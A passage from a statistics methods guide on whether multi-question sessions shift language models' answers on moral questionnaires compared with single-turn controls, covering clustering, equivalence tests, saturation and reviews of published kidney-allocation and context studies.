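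Jeripity Venkata paid about 95 dollars for 8,970 short requests. At that rate, the 2,000 requests would cost about 21 dollars per model configuration, and more if the model reasons at length before it answers.

Because this design leaves out the masked answer and the filler, its carryover estimate includes any effect of a longer input, and it can't separate the effect of being asked question 4 from the effect of the rating. If the carryover is large, filler is the first thing to add. In a survey with 20 scenarios, each comes first in only a twentieth of the random-order sessions, so the researcher should run one session per scenario as a separate condition. This takes little compute compared with the full session.

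## Analysing the difference between the two formats

The format shift is simply the control mean minus the session mean. It is harder to estimate how large a shift chance alone would produce, and to judge whether the observed shift matters to the study.

Two stories are too few to show the main difficulty, so suppose the researcher extends the questionnaire to eight people. Nadia, Victor and two others hide what they did, and the other four own up. One model rates how much blame each person deserves in ten sessions, and the researcher also asks about each person alone ten times. That makes 80 ratings per format. The numbers are invented:

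| Mean blame | Four who hid it | Four who owned up | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Single-turn control | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Format shift | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.4 |

Ratings of the same person vary around that person's mean with a standard deviation of 0.8.

### Signed and absolute averages

The signed average of the format shifts can be near zero even when every model has a large shift. If one model has a shift of +0.6 and another has −0.6, the signed average is 0, but the absolute average, which ignores the plus and minus signs, is 0.6. The signed average measures how far the format moves a result pooled over models. The absolute average measures how far it typically moves the result for a single model, which matters to anyone who ranks models or studies only one.

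Absolute averages have a drawback: noise can't cancel out in them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings and n the number of ratings per format. If the format makes no difference and all ratings are independent, the measured shift D varies around zero with a standard error (its standard deviation over repeated studies) of

s = σ√(2/n) = 0.8 × √(2/80) ≈ 0.13

If D follows a normal curve with density f, its average size regardless of sign is

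E|D| = 2∫₀^∞ x·f(x) dx = s√(2/π) ≈ 0.80s ≈ 0.10

If the format has no effect, a researcher should therefore expect an average absolute shift of 0.10 across 19 models. Adding models doesn't lower this noise floor, although it does reduce the standard error of the signed average, which is about 0.03 for 19 models. Only collecting more answers per model lowers the floor, and halving it takes 320 answers per format.

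Subtracting the floor from the observed average overcorrects. A model with a true shift of 0.10 would show an absolute difference of about 0.13 on average, so subtracting the floor of 0.10 would leave only 0.03. The expected value of D² is the squared true shift plus s², so a researcher can average the squared observed shifts, subtract the average squared standard error and take the square root. If the squared observed shifts average 0.04, the estimate of the typical true shift is √(0.04 − 0.016), or about 0.15.

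Lowering the sampling temperature would also reduce the noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the lower temperature is what the researcher wants to study. A model that answers 6 in 73% of draws and 5 in the rest has a mean of 5.73. Near a temperature of zero, its mean is 6, so lowering the temperature removes the noise but also changes the quantity being measured. If the interface provides the probability of each digit, the researcher can compute the mean directly, which eliminates sampling noise in the control. In a session, this removes only the noise in the current answer, because the earlier answers still vary. The method also requires a model that answers without reasoning first.

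### Why 80 answers can count as 18

The calculation so far treats all 80 session ratings as independent, but they come from only ten sessions. If the model happens to rate Nadia harshly in one session, it may rate the other seven harshly too, and those eight ratings then contain less information than eight from separate conversations.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation for clusters of equal size B:

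design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. With eight answers per session and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5, so the 80 answers carry about as much information as 80/4.5 ≈ 18 independent ones. To estimate ρ for this survey, the researcher should first subtract each person's mean rating, because every session contains the same eight people and the differences between them would otherwise count as variation within sessions.

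The standard error of the session mean is then 0.8 × √(4.5/80) ≈ 0.19. The control ratings come from separate conversations, so their mean still has a standard error of 0.09. The standard error of the shift is √(0.19² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.21, which raises the noise floor for the shift's absolute size from 0.10 to 0.17.

Correcting the standard error changes the conclusion from the invented data. With the naive standard error of 0.13, the shift of +0.4 has a p-value of 0.002, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift at least this large in 0.2% of studies. With the correct standard error, the p-value is about 0.08.

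Asking about more people in each session hardly helps. As B grows, the number of independent answers approaches the number of sessions divided by ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, ten sessions never give more than 20 independent answers. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which everyone in a cluster is identical and measuring more than one of them has no advantage. The correlation can also be negative, for example if a harsh rating makes the next person look better by contrast. The design effect is then below 1, and the naive standard error is too large.

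The problem is common in tests of language models. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. When Miller allowed for this grouping, the standard error of a model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

The session is the right unit of analysis for claims about one model and these eight stories. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, stresses that the unit depends on the claim. For a claim about language models in general, each model counts once, however many answers it gave, and Lin would treat results from fewer than five models as purely descriptive. According to *GYROval* (2026), tests on 11 to 20 models with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8 to 12%. For a claim about stories of wrongdoing in general, the eight stories are a small sample. A multilevel model with separate random effects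 for sessions and stories can account for both kinds of sampling.

### Resampling whole sessions

The bootstrap is a way to estimate uncertainty without a formula for it. The program repeatedly draws new datasets from the observed one and records how much the result varies. It has to draw whole sessions here, because drawing single ratings would break up the correlation. For the eight-person survey, the steps are:

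1. Draw ten sessions at random from the ten, with replacement, and keep all eight ratings of each. Some sessions will appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each person, draw ten isolated ratings, with replacement, from that person's ten.
3. Compute the format shift and anything else of interest.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval.

The researcher doesn't need to know ρ, and the same program works for medians, differences between groups or the share of 7s.

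The method is less reliable with few sessions. The simulation study *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* notes that resampling whole clusters slightly underestimates the variance, though the bias is small unless there are very few clusters. For a simple mean, the estimated variance with k sessions is (k − 1)/k of the correct value, so the standard error is about 5% too small with ten sessions and 11% too small with five.

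For means, an even simpler method is to average the eight ratings in each session and analyse the ten averages. Suppose these are 4.38, 4.63, 4.88, 5.00, 5.25, 5.38, 5.50, 5.75, 6.00 and 6.25. Their standard deviation is 0.60, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.19, the same as the design-effect method gives. With a t distribution, which allows for the small number of sessions, the 95% interval for the format shift runs from −0.05 to +0.85. Lin recommends such averages as a first choice when the variation within a session isn't of interest.

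### Whether the main contrast changes

Researchers who survey a model are usually more interested in a contrast than in a mean rating. They may want to know, for example, whether people who hide a wrong get more blame than people who own up. In the invented data, this contrast is 5.9 − 4.7 = 1.2 points in the session and 6.0 − 5.4 = 0.6 points in the control, so half the apparent effect of hiding a wrong depends on the session.

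The correlation within sessions makes this comparison more precise, because a harsh session raises the ratings of both groups and the harshness cancels out in the subtraction. If every pair of ratings in a session has the same correlation, the variance of one session's contrast is

σ²(1 − ρ)(1/4 + 1/4) = 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16

Over ten sessions, that gives a standard error of 0.13. The standard error is 0.18 for the contrast in the control and 0.22 for the change between formats. The change of −0.6 is 2.7 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.01, so in this example the evidence for a change in the contrast is stronger than the evidence for the overall shift of +0.4.

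Detecting a change between formats requires testing the difference between the two contrasts. Testing the contrast separately in each format would have missed the change here, because the contrast is well above zero in both. A researcher could truthfully report that the finding holds under both formats without mentioning that the contrast halved. Separate tests can also wrongly suggest a change when the two contrasts are nearly equal but only one is significant.

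A second model might have the same session means but control means of 6.3 and 5.1. Its overall shift is also +0.4, but its contrast is 1.2 in both formats, so a study of whether concealment attracts blame could rely on its session data. The shift of 0.4 matters if the study compares the model's level of blame with that of people who answered each question first.

### Ranks and whole distributions

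The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't need the equal steps that a mean assumes. It compares every control rating with every session rating and estimates the quantity that *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Effects for Clustered Data* (2022) defines as

P(session < control) + ½P(session = control)

This value is 0.5 if neither format tends to give higher ratings. These invented cases show that a rank test can find a difference when the means are equal, and that a rank test and a comparison of means can both miss a difference that is clear from the full distributions. The last column gives the overlap between the two distributions, calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares at each rating and adding them up.

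| Session answers | Control answers | Difference in means | Mann–Whitney quantity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half 5, half 6 | 20% 5, 60% 6, 20% 7 | +0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| all 5 | 25% 2, 75% 6 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| all 4 | half 1, half 7 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the middle row, the control rating is usually higher, but a few very low ratings offset this in the mean. In the bottom row, neither the mean nor the rank comparison shows a difference, although the two formats never produce the same answer. According to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, the Mann–Whitney test can also give a small p-value when the distributions differ only in spread. Researchers should therefore look at the distributions before reporting a significant result as a difference in medians.

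*How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) turns the overlap into a permutation test. The program shuffles the format labels many times, recomputes the overlap after each shuffle and counts how often it is at least as low as the observed one. The shuffles are needed because two finite samples from the same distribution rarely overlap completely. With a seven-point scale, the program can sum the shares directly, without the smoothing that continuous data need.

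In their ordinary form, both tests assume that ratings are independent. Jiang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Wilcoxon Rank-Based Tests for Clustered Data with R Package clusrank*, explain that positive correlation within clusters makes the ordinary p-values too small, and their software offers corrected versions. One compares only clusters of equal size, which leaves nothing to compare here because each session is a cluster of eight and each isolated answer is a cluster of one. Another, by Datta and Satten, allows clusters of different sizes and different correlations in the two groups, so it suits this design better.

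### Many questions, many tests

Six questions and 19 model configurations give 114 format shifts to test. If the format had no effect, a 5% threshold would still produce about six significant results by chance. Two corrections for this are common. To compare them, suppose the p-values for six questions, from smallest to largest, are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.60.

- *Holm's procedure* limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Only 0.004 passes, because 0.011 is above 0.010.
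- *The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. It looks for the largest p-value that is at most 0.05 × its rank/6 and accepts that one and everything smaller. The first four pass, since 0.030 is below 0.033 and 0.045 is above 0.042.

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, five tests would pass. Lin suggests naming one or a few main comparisons before collecting data and applying Holm's procedure to those. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a fixed set of exploratory tests. For an open-ended search, researchers should report estimates and intervals without claiming significance. The obvious main test for a format comparison is whether the study's main contrast changes between formats.

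### Evidence that the format makes no material difference

Researchers often run a single-turn control hoping to find no difference. A non-significant p-value can't establish that, because a small or noisy study can produce one even when the shift is large. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test for this purpose. The researcher chooses the smallest shift that would matter, say 0.3 points, and tests two hypotheses, that the true shift is above +0.3 and that it is below −0.3. Rejecting both at the 5% level supports the conclusion that any shift is too small to matter. Both are rejected exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely between −0.3 and +0.3.

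The table applies bounds of ±0.3 to four invented results, with the same spread and correlation as before and eight isolated answers per session.

| Sessions | Format shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.1 | −0.27 to +0.47 | unresolved |
| 40 | +0.1 | −0.08 to +0.28 | no material difference |
| 200 | +0.2 | +0.12 to +0.28 | a real difference, too small to matter |
| 40 | +0.6 | +0.42 to +0.78 | a material difference |

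The top two rows have the same estimate, and neither differs significantly from zero, but only the 40-session study can rule out a shift large enough to matter.

Researchers have to choose the bounds themselves, because no formula gives them. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what smallest difference would still support the theory. In a survey, researchers can judge this against the size of the main contrast. If hiding a wrong raises blame by 1.2 points, a researcher might accept a change of up to a quarter of that, or 0.3 points. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the bounds in advance. Someone who chooses them afterwards can make almost any result count as equivalent.

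### The QQ equality for pairs of questions

When a researcher has asked two yes/no questions in both orders, there is one further test, the QQ (quantum question) equality. Suppose question A is whether Nadia deserves a penalty and question B is whether Victor does. The equality holds if the two answers differ equally often in both orders:

q = P(answers differ, A first) − P(answers differ, B first) = 0

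Wang and Busemeyer predicted that the share of respondents who answer yes to one question and no to the other is the same whichever question comes first. They derived this from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering a question changes the state that produces the next answer. The prediction has no adjustable parameters and fits human responses well. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two answers differed in 22.1% of cases in one order and 22.5% in the other. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016), although critical of such models, cites statistical support for the prediction from 70 national field experiments.

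Passing the test doesn't show that a respondent follows the quantum model, because ordinary repetition passes too. Kang proves this for the simple repetition model that also fits the Clinton–Gore poll. The table shows an example in which Nadia gets 80% Yes and Victor 50% when each is asked about first.

| | Repeats either answer 40% of the time | Repeats a Yes 60% and a No 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
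| Yes for Victor, asked second | 62% | 72% |
| Yes for Nadia, asked second | 68% | 78% |
| Answers differ, Nadia first | 30% | 24% |
| Answers differ, Victor first | 30% | 36% |
| q | 0 | −0.12 |

Equal repetition shifts the answers to both questions by 12 points and still gives a q of exactly zero, so the equality can't be used to tell whether order effects exist. Unequal repetition fails the test here, but it would pass if both questions got the same share of Yes when asked first. Failing the test rules out the standard quantum model and equal repetition, but leaves many other explanations open, including more general quantum models.

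Kang tried the test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three were copies with the names changed, and five were new. The program used scripted first answers and read the probabilities directly from the model. A pair passed if its q was between −0.02 and 0.02; five pairs passed and 13 failed.

A pair of questions can pass even when their order has a large effect on the answers. In one pair that passed, with question A first, the model answered Yes to both questions 39% of the time and No to both otherwise. With question B first, it always answered No to both. The order changed the rate of Yes answers to each question by 39 percentage points, but q was zero because the two answers always matched in both orders.

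The failures were hard to interpret too. Thirteen of the pairs used the letters A and B as answer labels, and Kang ran these with both assignments of letters to answers. For one pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 doesn't represent either result. In four of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed the verdict.

### Saturation

Kang traces much of this difficulty to *saturation*, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Kang calls a pair saturated if the likelier answer has a probability above 99% at more than half of the points where the program measured it. Seventeen of the 18 pairs met this criterion. When nearly every answer is certain, q depends on whether a few answers flip, and very different mechanisms can produce the same flips.

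The technical checks didn't reveal the problem. The model put almost all its probability on the two permitted labels, and sampled answers agreed with the probabilities in the cases Kang checked. Giving the model a survey-respondent persona barely reduced the saturation, though it moved one pair's q from −0.01 to −1.00, the lowest possible value. Kang doesn't claim that other models behave this way, since the pilot covers one small model and one answer format.

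Rating scales usually leave more spread. For 19 model configurations at a temperature of 1, Hosseini and colleagues measured how often a model gave its most common rating under one condition. The median across configurations was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. Individual questions can still be saturated, which affects the analysis in several ways:

- Standardised effect sizes become meaningless. If 79 of 80 answers are 6 and one is 7, the standard deviation is 0.11. A shift of 0.1 points is then almost a full standard deviation, which psychologists would normally call large. The shift in scale points is easier to interpret.
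- Identical answers don't prove certainty. After 80 identical answers from separate conversations, the probability of a different answer could still be as high as 3.7%, at 95% confidence.
- A session that moves the probability of a 7 from 99.99% to 99% may leave all 80 answers unchanged.

A simple rule for ratings is to flag any question where one number makes up more than 95% of the answers in both formats. Token probabilities, if the interface provides them, may reveal a shift that isn't visible in the answers. Another option is to vary the wording or the persona and run every variant in both formats. However, the spread between personas differs from the randomness of one prompt, and opposite shifts can cancel in the average, so Kang recommends reporting the results for each variant as well as the average.

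### Deciding and reporting

The change in the main contrast should settle whether the session results can stand.

| 90% interval for the change in the main contrast | What to do |
|---|---|
| Wholly between the bounds | Keep the session result and report the control as support |
| Wholly beyond one bound | Report both contrasts, and use the control's for claims about the questions asked alone |
| Across a bound | Call the matter unresolved and collect more data |

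In the eight-person survey, the contrast changed by −0.6, with a 90% interval from −0.97 to −0.23. The interval excludes zero but crosses −0.3, the bound for a material change, so the change is probably real but may be too small to matter. The control adds more uncertainty than the sessions, with a standard error of 0.18 compared with 0.13, and its isolated requests are also cheaper to run. Increasing them from 80 to 320 would narrow the interval to about −0.87 to −0.33 if the estimate stayed the same, and the change would then count as material.

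If the overall mean shifts but the contrast doesn't, the researcher can still use the contrast but shouldn't compare the session's mean with a benchmark from another format. If the main question is saturated in both formats, identical means are weak evidence that the session has no influence.

A report on the comparison should include:

- the model version, settings and dates for both formats
- the number of sessions, answers per session, isolated requests per question, and refusals or unreadable replies in each format
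- the mean, standard deviation and share of the most common answer for every question in both formats
- the signed and absolute average shifts, with the noise floor next to the absolute one
- the unit of analysis, the intraclass correlation and the method used for the intervals
- the main contrast in each format, and the change between them with its interval
- the equivalence bounds, the reason for them and whether the researcher set them before seeing the data
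- every comparison the researcher ran, including abandoned ones, and the correction for multiple tests
- the exact prompts, raw replies and analysis code

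## Effects measured on moral questionnaires

Hosseini and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of the two formats on moral questions in their August 2026 kidney-allocation study. They ran their questionnaire in sessions, then again with every question in a new conversation, and concluded that the session format "does not create or inflate any of the key patterns". Their results support the claim that it doesn't create the patterns, but show that it inflates at least one of them.

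### Two patients, one kidney

In every scenario, Patient A and Patient B need the same kidney. They are alike except that B has a harmful habit, such as heavy drinking or smoking. The scenarios and questions come from two earlier experiments with people, which provide the human baseline.

The eight *behaviour scenarios* combine four habits (alcohol, drugs, smoking and poor diet) with two endings, in which B either stops or continues after the diagnosis. In each one, A gets the kidney because of B's habit. The model then rates, from 1 (definitely no) to 5 (definitely yes), whether B is responsible for the habit, for the kidney failure and for not getting the kidney.

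In every *knowledge scenario*, B has stopped the habit. The 18 scenarios combine three habits with six versions of what the patients had known or heard about the risk. The model first chooses whether the kidney goes to A, to B or to one of them at random. It then rates four statements from 1 to 7: that deciding on the basis of B's habit would be unfair, that B was responsible for the habit, that B was responsible for the kidney failure, and that missing out on the kidney would be B's own fault.

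The 12 models include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and make up 19 configurations. Each configuration completed ten sessions per set, and each session covered the whole set of eight or 18 scenarios in one conversation.

The main finding is what Hosseini and colleagues call a judgment–consequence gap. Models judge B responsible, much as people do, but don't use this judgment to decide who gets the kidney. People chose A in 67.6% of cases and B in 3.2%, leaving about 29% for the random option. The models chose the random option in 83% of cases.

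### What changed when each question stood alone

The average absolute format shift was 0.44 points on the five-point scale (11% of the distance between its ends) and 0.56 points on the seven-point scale (9%). For the behaviour scenarios, the paper also gives a signed shift for each question, which is the control mean minus the session mean.

| B is responsible for | People | Models, session | Format shift | Models, control |
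|---|---|---|---|---|
| the habit | 4.42 | 4.43 | −0.39 | 4.04 |
| the kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | −0.21 | 3.55 |
| not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.37 | +0.15 | 3.52 |

Which questions models and people agree on depends on the format. In the sessions, they agree almost perfectly about the habit, and the models are about 0.2 points more lenient than people on the other two questions. In the single-turn control, the models are almost 0.4 points more lenient than people about the habit and the kidney failure, and nearly match them on the third question.

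Ratings also fall more from the first question to the third in the sessions (1.06 points) than in the control (0.52), with people in between (0.86). Hosseini and colleagues argue that models agree with people about the behaviour itself but attribute less responsibility than people do as the questions approach the denial of treatment. This describes the sessions but not the isolated answers in the control.

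The share of random allocations fell from 83% in the sessions to 64% in the control. This shrank the difference from people by roughly a third, from about 53 percentage points to 35. The direction of the finding is clearly unchanged. Even if every non-random choice in the control had gone to A, A would have been chosen in only 36% of cases, about half as often as people chose A. But the session inflated the pattern, and according to the paper, session context reinforces the tendency to randomise. The 19-point change is about as large as the one from renaming the option "decline to choose".

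An average fall of 19 points could come from a moderate change in most of the 19 configurations, or from a complete switch in three or four of them. The paper breaks down the rating shifts by model, but not the allocation shift.

Hosseini and colleagues report an average signed shift of −0.04 across the four ratings in the knowledge scenarios, and take this as a sign that the session doesn't systematically raise or lower scores. This average can't show whether the models moved closer to people, because changes in opposite directions could cancel out. In the sessions, the models rated unfairness higher than people did (5.6 against 3.9) and the other three statements lower, so a move towards the human answers would lower the first rating and raise the other three. The absolute shift of 0.56 is about a third of the human–model difference on unfairness, and about as large as the whole difference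 on responsibility for the habit (5.38 against 5.95).

### How well the sessions match the human experiments

Hosseini and colleagues reply that the human data exist only for a sequential questionnaire, so comparing people with the models' sessions keeps the conditions matched. That comparison gives the difference between models' and people's first answers only if the two sequences are alike and shift models and people equally.

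In the behaviour experiment, people and models saw fairly similar sequences, since the 188 people saw all eight scenarios, as the models did. In the knowledge experiment, each of 445 people saw only three scenarios, one per habit, and the patients had the same level of knowledge in all three. The models received 18 scenarios with six levels of knowledge in one conversation. The allocation results, which show the largest difference between people and models, come from the knowledge experiment, where the sequences were least similar.

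The mismatch also affects the study's second main finding, that whether patients could have known the risk affects models' ratings much more than people's. In the sessions, the models' average fault rating was 3.82 when the patients knew the risk and 1.45 when they had no access to the information. Among people, the averages at the three knowledge levels differed by at most 0.61. But a model may have rated an informed smoker just before rating an uninformed one, while nobody in the human experiment saw both. Hosseini and colleagues report that a lack of access still sharply lowered the models' responsibility ratings in the control. The size of that effect is fairer to compare with the human result.

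The human experiment also has something close to a first-answer baseline, because it presented the three scenarios in random order and about 148 people should have seen each one first. Hosseini and colleagues couldn't use this baseline because they had only summary statistics for each condition.

### What could have moved the answers

The largest signed shift in a rating was on responsibility for the habit, and the 19-point shift was in the allocation choice. Each of these questions comes first in its scenario, so a model that answers without reasoning hasn't yet given any answers about the current patients. Within-scenario anchoring therefore can't explain either shift. The paper's example of anchoring, a responsibility rating influencing a later allocation decision, can't occur within a knowledge scenario because the allocation comes before the ratings. A reasoning model is a partial exception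 because it can work out all its answers before it writes the first one.

This makes carryover across scenarios a plausible explanation, but the effect could also come from other questions about the same scenario. As noted earlier, the sessions appear to have put all the questions about a scenario in one message. If so, when the model chose who should get the kidney, its input already included the statement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's habit. The control did not include that statement, which could easily make a random choice more attractive, even in the first scenario of a session.

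To separate the two explanations, a researcher could start a new conversation for each scenario but keep all five questions in one message. If the share of random choices stayed near 83%, the other questions would be the cause. If it fell to around 64%, the cause would be the earlier scenarios and the answers to them.

If carryover is the cause, it must involve more than plain repetition. Suppose a model repeats its previous allocation with probability r and otherwise answers as it would in isolation, choosing randomly 64% of the time. Its long-run share of random choices, s, then satisfies

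s = r·s + (1 − r)·0.64

The solution is s = 0.64 for any r below 1, so repeating every kind of choice equally often doesn't raise the share. The model would have to repeat random choices more often than choices of a patient. For example, if it repeats a random choice five times out of eight and never repeats the choice of a patient, then

s = 0.64 + 0.36 × (5/8) × s

This gives a share of 83%. The calculation treats 19 configurations as one model, so it shows only that a moderate asymmetry would be enough.

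The models' explanations suggest a possible source of such an asymmetry. Hosseini and colleagues collected reasoning or written rationales for 450 allocation choices by five configurations. In 279 of these, the model rated B as highly responsible and still chose randomly. In 97% of those cases, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then gave a fairness reason for setting it aside. A principle of equal treatment applies equally to the next pair of patients, so a model that has already stated it may be more likely to apply it again. But the prompts for this part of the study asked for reasoning, while the main sessions asked only for answers in a fixed format.

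### How much of the shift is noise

Each comparison between the formats covers one configuration and one rating question. Of 130 comparisons (nineteen configurations and seven questions would give 133), 72% were significant at the 5% level. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this mainly to the large number of ratings in each comparison. However, each configuration's session ratings come from only ten conversations per set, and the ordinary Mann–Whitney test treats the ratings as independent. Elsewhere in the paper, Hosseini and colleagues average each configuration's answers to avoid counting near-identical replies as separate evidence.

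The design effect can be used to estimate roughly how many comparisons clustering would make significant by chance. Suppose the format makes no difference, and ratings from the same session have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example. In the behaviour scenarios, each session has eight ratings per question, so the design effect is 4.5. The true standard error of the difference is then √((4.5 + 1)/2) ≈ 1.66 times the one used in the test, and about 24% of comparisons would be significant by chance. In the knowledge scenarios, with 18 ratings per session, the figure would be about 39%. Overall, clustering could make about a third of the comparisons significant without any real shift. That is still far below 72%, so many of the shifts are probably real, but the published tests can't show which ones.

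The average absolute shift also includes some noise. Assuming a standard deviation of 1 point and the same correlation, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.21 in the behaviour scenarios, roughly half the observed 0.44. The actual amount of noise depends on the correlation, which the paper doesn't report. The paper also doesn't specify how large a shift would have counted as material, so its conclusion that the results are "qualitatively unchanged" is based on their direction.

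### Keeping an earlier recommendation in view

The kidney sessions repeatedly present the same case with one detail changed. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) studied a single such change. They asked four models to divide a probability between two patients competing for medical treatment. Person A had an 85% chance of successful treatment and Person B had 82.5%. They then repeated the case with one added sentence about the patients' circumstances, for example that B was a primary caregiver. In one condition, they kept the first question and the model's answer in the conversation. In the other, they asked the second question in a new conversation.

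The outcome was how far the added sentence moved the probability towards B. Eight personal attributes and four models gave 32 comparisons between the conditions. Sixteen were significant, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

| Model | Larger move towards B with the earlier answer in view | Larger move towards B in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 |
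| Kimi K2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1 | 4 |

For DeepSeek, the earlier answer mostly anchored the next one. For the other three models, it tended to make the new sentence more influential. The probabilities didn't drift when the researchers repeated the case word for word, so an earlier answer alone wasn't enough to change the next one. Gibson and colleagues suggest that when a model gets the same question again with an extra sentence, it infers that the sentence is supposed to matter.

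The same inference could affect the knowledge scenarios. After several descriptions of the same two patients that differ only in what the patients knew, a model may infer that the study is about knowledge and give it more weight. The model would then be more sensitive to knowledge when the scenarios share a session than when each is presented alone. DeepSeek's results are a reason not to assume this for every model.

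The experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier answer from that of the earlier question, because the new conversation contained neither. Gibson and colleagues ran the new-conversation condition only for low-stakes scheduling decisions between patients with nearly equal prospects. In the continuing conversations, the added sentence had less influence when the patients' prospects differed more.

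### When the context contains arguments

Some studies report much larger effects of context on moral answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position, gave them a task that filled the conversation with text, and then asked again. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns in the debate and persuasion tasks, and political survey questions in the reading and research tasks. The table gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, for the four models that did all four tasks.

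| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

These figures come from debates, so they don't measure carryover in a survey. In a debate, another model argues for the opposite position, and a model that changes its answer may be responding to a good argument. A session about Nadia and Victor contains stories, questions and ratings, but nobody argues that Victor deserves less blame. The safety requests also aren't typical questions, because two models had disagreed on them.

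The percentages also include some random variation. If a model chooses one of two options 80% of the time, its answers in two independent conversations will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The headline figures don't subtract this random disagreement. It would be zero for a model that always gives the same answer in isolation, so each model and question needs its own correction.

In a follow-up test that is more relevant to surveys, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each political question from the reading material. With the full conservative texts, Grok 4 had changed its position in 90% of cases on a selected set of topics. With 10 to 200 sentences removed, it still did so in 83% to 90% of cases. Text that doesn't directly address a question may therefore still change the answer. But the remaining text came from books with a political slant, which a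 series of neutral rating questions doesn't have.

*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) is closer to a moral questionnaire because its context consists of stories about conduct. The study gave eight models a narrated history of morally good or bad deeds, followed by the same choice in both cases. Replacing one history with the other changed the probability of the moral choice by 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The largest effect had a confidence interval of 6.8 to 24.6 points. When the history belonged to a different named person, its effect was weaker in four models, though it still changed the choices of three. This version is the better guide to a questionnaire like the one about Nadia and Victor, where each scenario has a new person. Neither version includes the model's own earlier ratings.

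### Moral studies that isolate each scenario

To avoid this problem, which they call context contamination, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave every scenario its own conversation in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of 22 models. The "context" in the title refers to details within a scenario. Emphasising the benefits of breaking a moral rule, describing a victim's suffering vividly or making the victim a relative typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke the rule.

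The 19-point shift in random allocation in the kidney results is larger than the typical effect of these changes, which the researchers chose because they alter human moral judgments. The tasks and models differ, so this rough comparison can't show which kind of change generally matters more.

Sauter and Schirmer also matched their human survey more closely to the models' task. Each of the 132 participants saw only one version of a given scenario, so nobody could compare the version with a stranger to the one with a relative. The knowledge sessions in the kidney study lack this safeguard. Earlier dilemmas could still influence the participants' answers to later ones.

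*Think Before You Lie* (2026), a study of honesty in moral dilemmas, also presented each scenario in isolation. It notes that people often judge a bad deed less severely after considering a worse one, and that it didn't test whether a sequence of dilemmas would shift the models' responses in the same way. Isolating the scenarios kept any such contrast effect out of the results, so they can't be used to estimate its size.

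For general moral scales, the relevant comparison is between one item per prompt and the whole questionnaire at once, which is a battery rather than a session. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) makes this comparison for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It also varies the order of the response scale, which helps separate an effect of format from a preference for one end of the scale.

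This questionnaire scores each foundation by summing six items rated from 1 to 6, so small shifts in the items can add up to a large shift in the score. In the kidney study's behaviour scenarios, the average absolute shift was 11% of the scale's range. If the format moved every item by that much in the same direction, each item would move by 0.55 points and the foundation's score by 3.3. In a sample of 1,282 Norwegians, the scores for loyalty, authority and purity were 5 to 7 points below those for care and fairness. A 3.3-point shift in only one of these two groups of foundations would change the difference between them by about half. An equal shift in all 30 items would leave the difference unchanged, so a researcher who compares formats on this questionnaire should report the shift for each foundation separately.

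## Effects measured on attitude and personality questionnaires

A personality test lists dozens of short statements with the same answer options, so a model has many chances to repeat an earlier answer. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-item test of the Big Five traits, once with each item in a new conversation, which is a true single-turn control, and once with all the items in one conversation. The models, which include GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

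### More identical answers in a session

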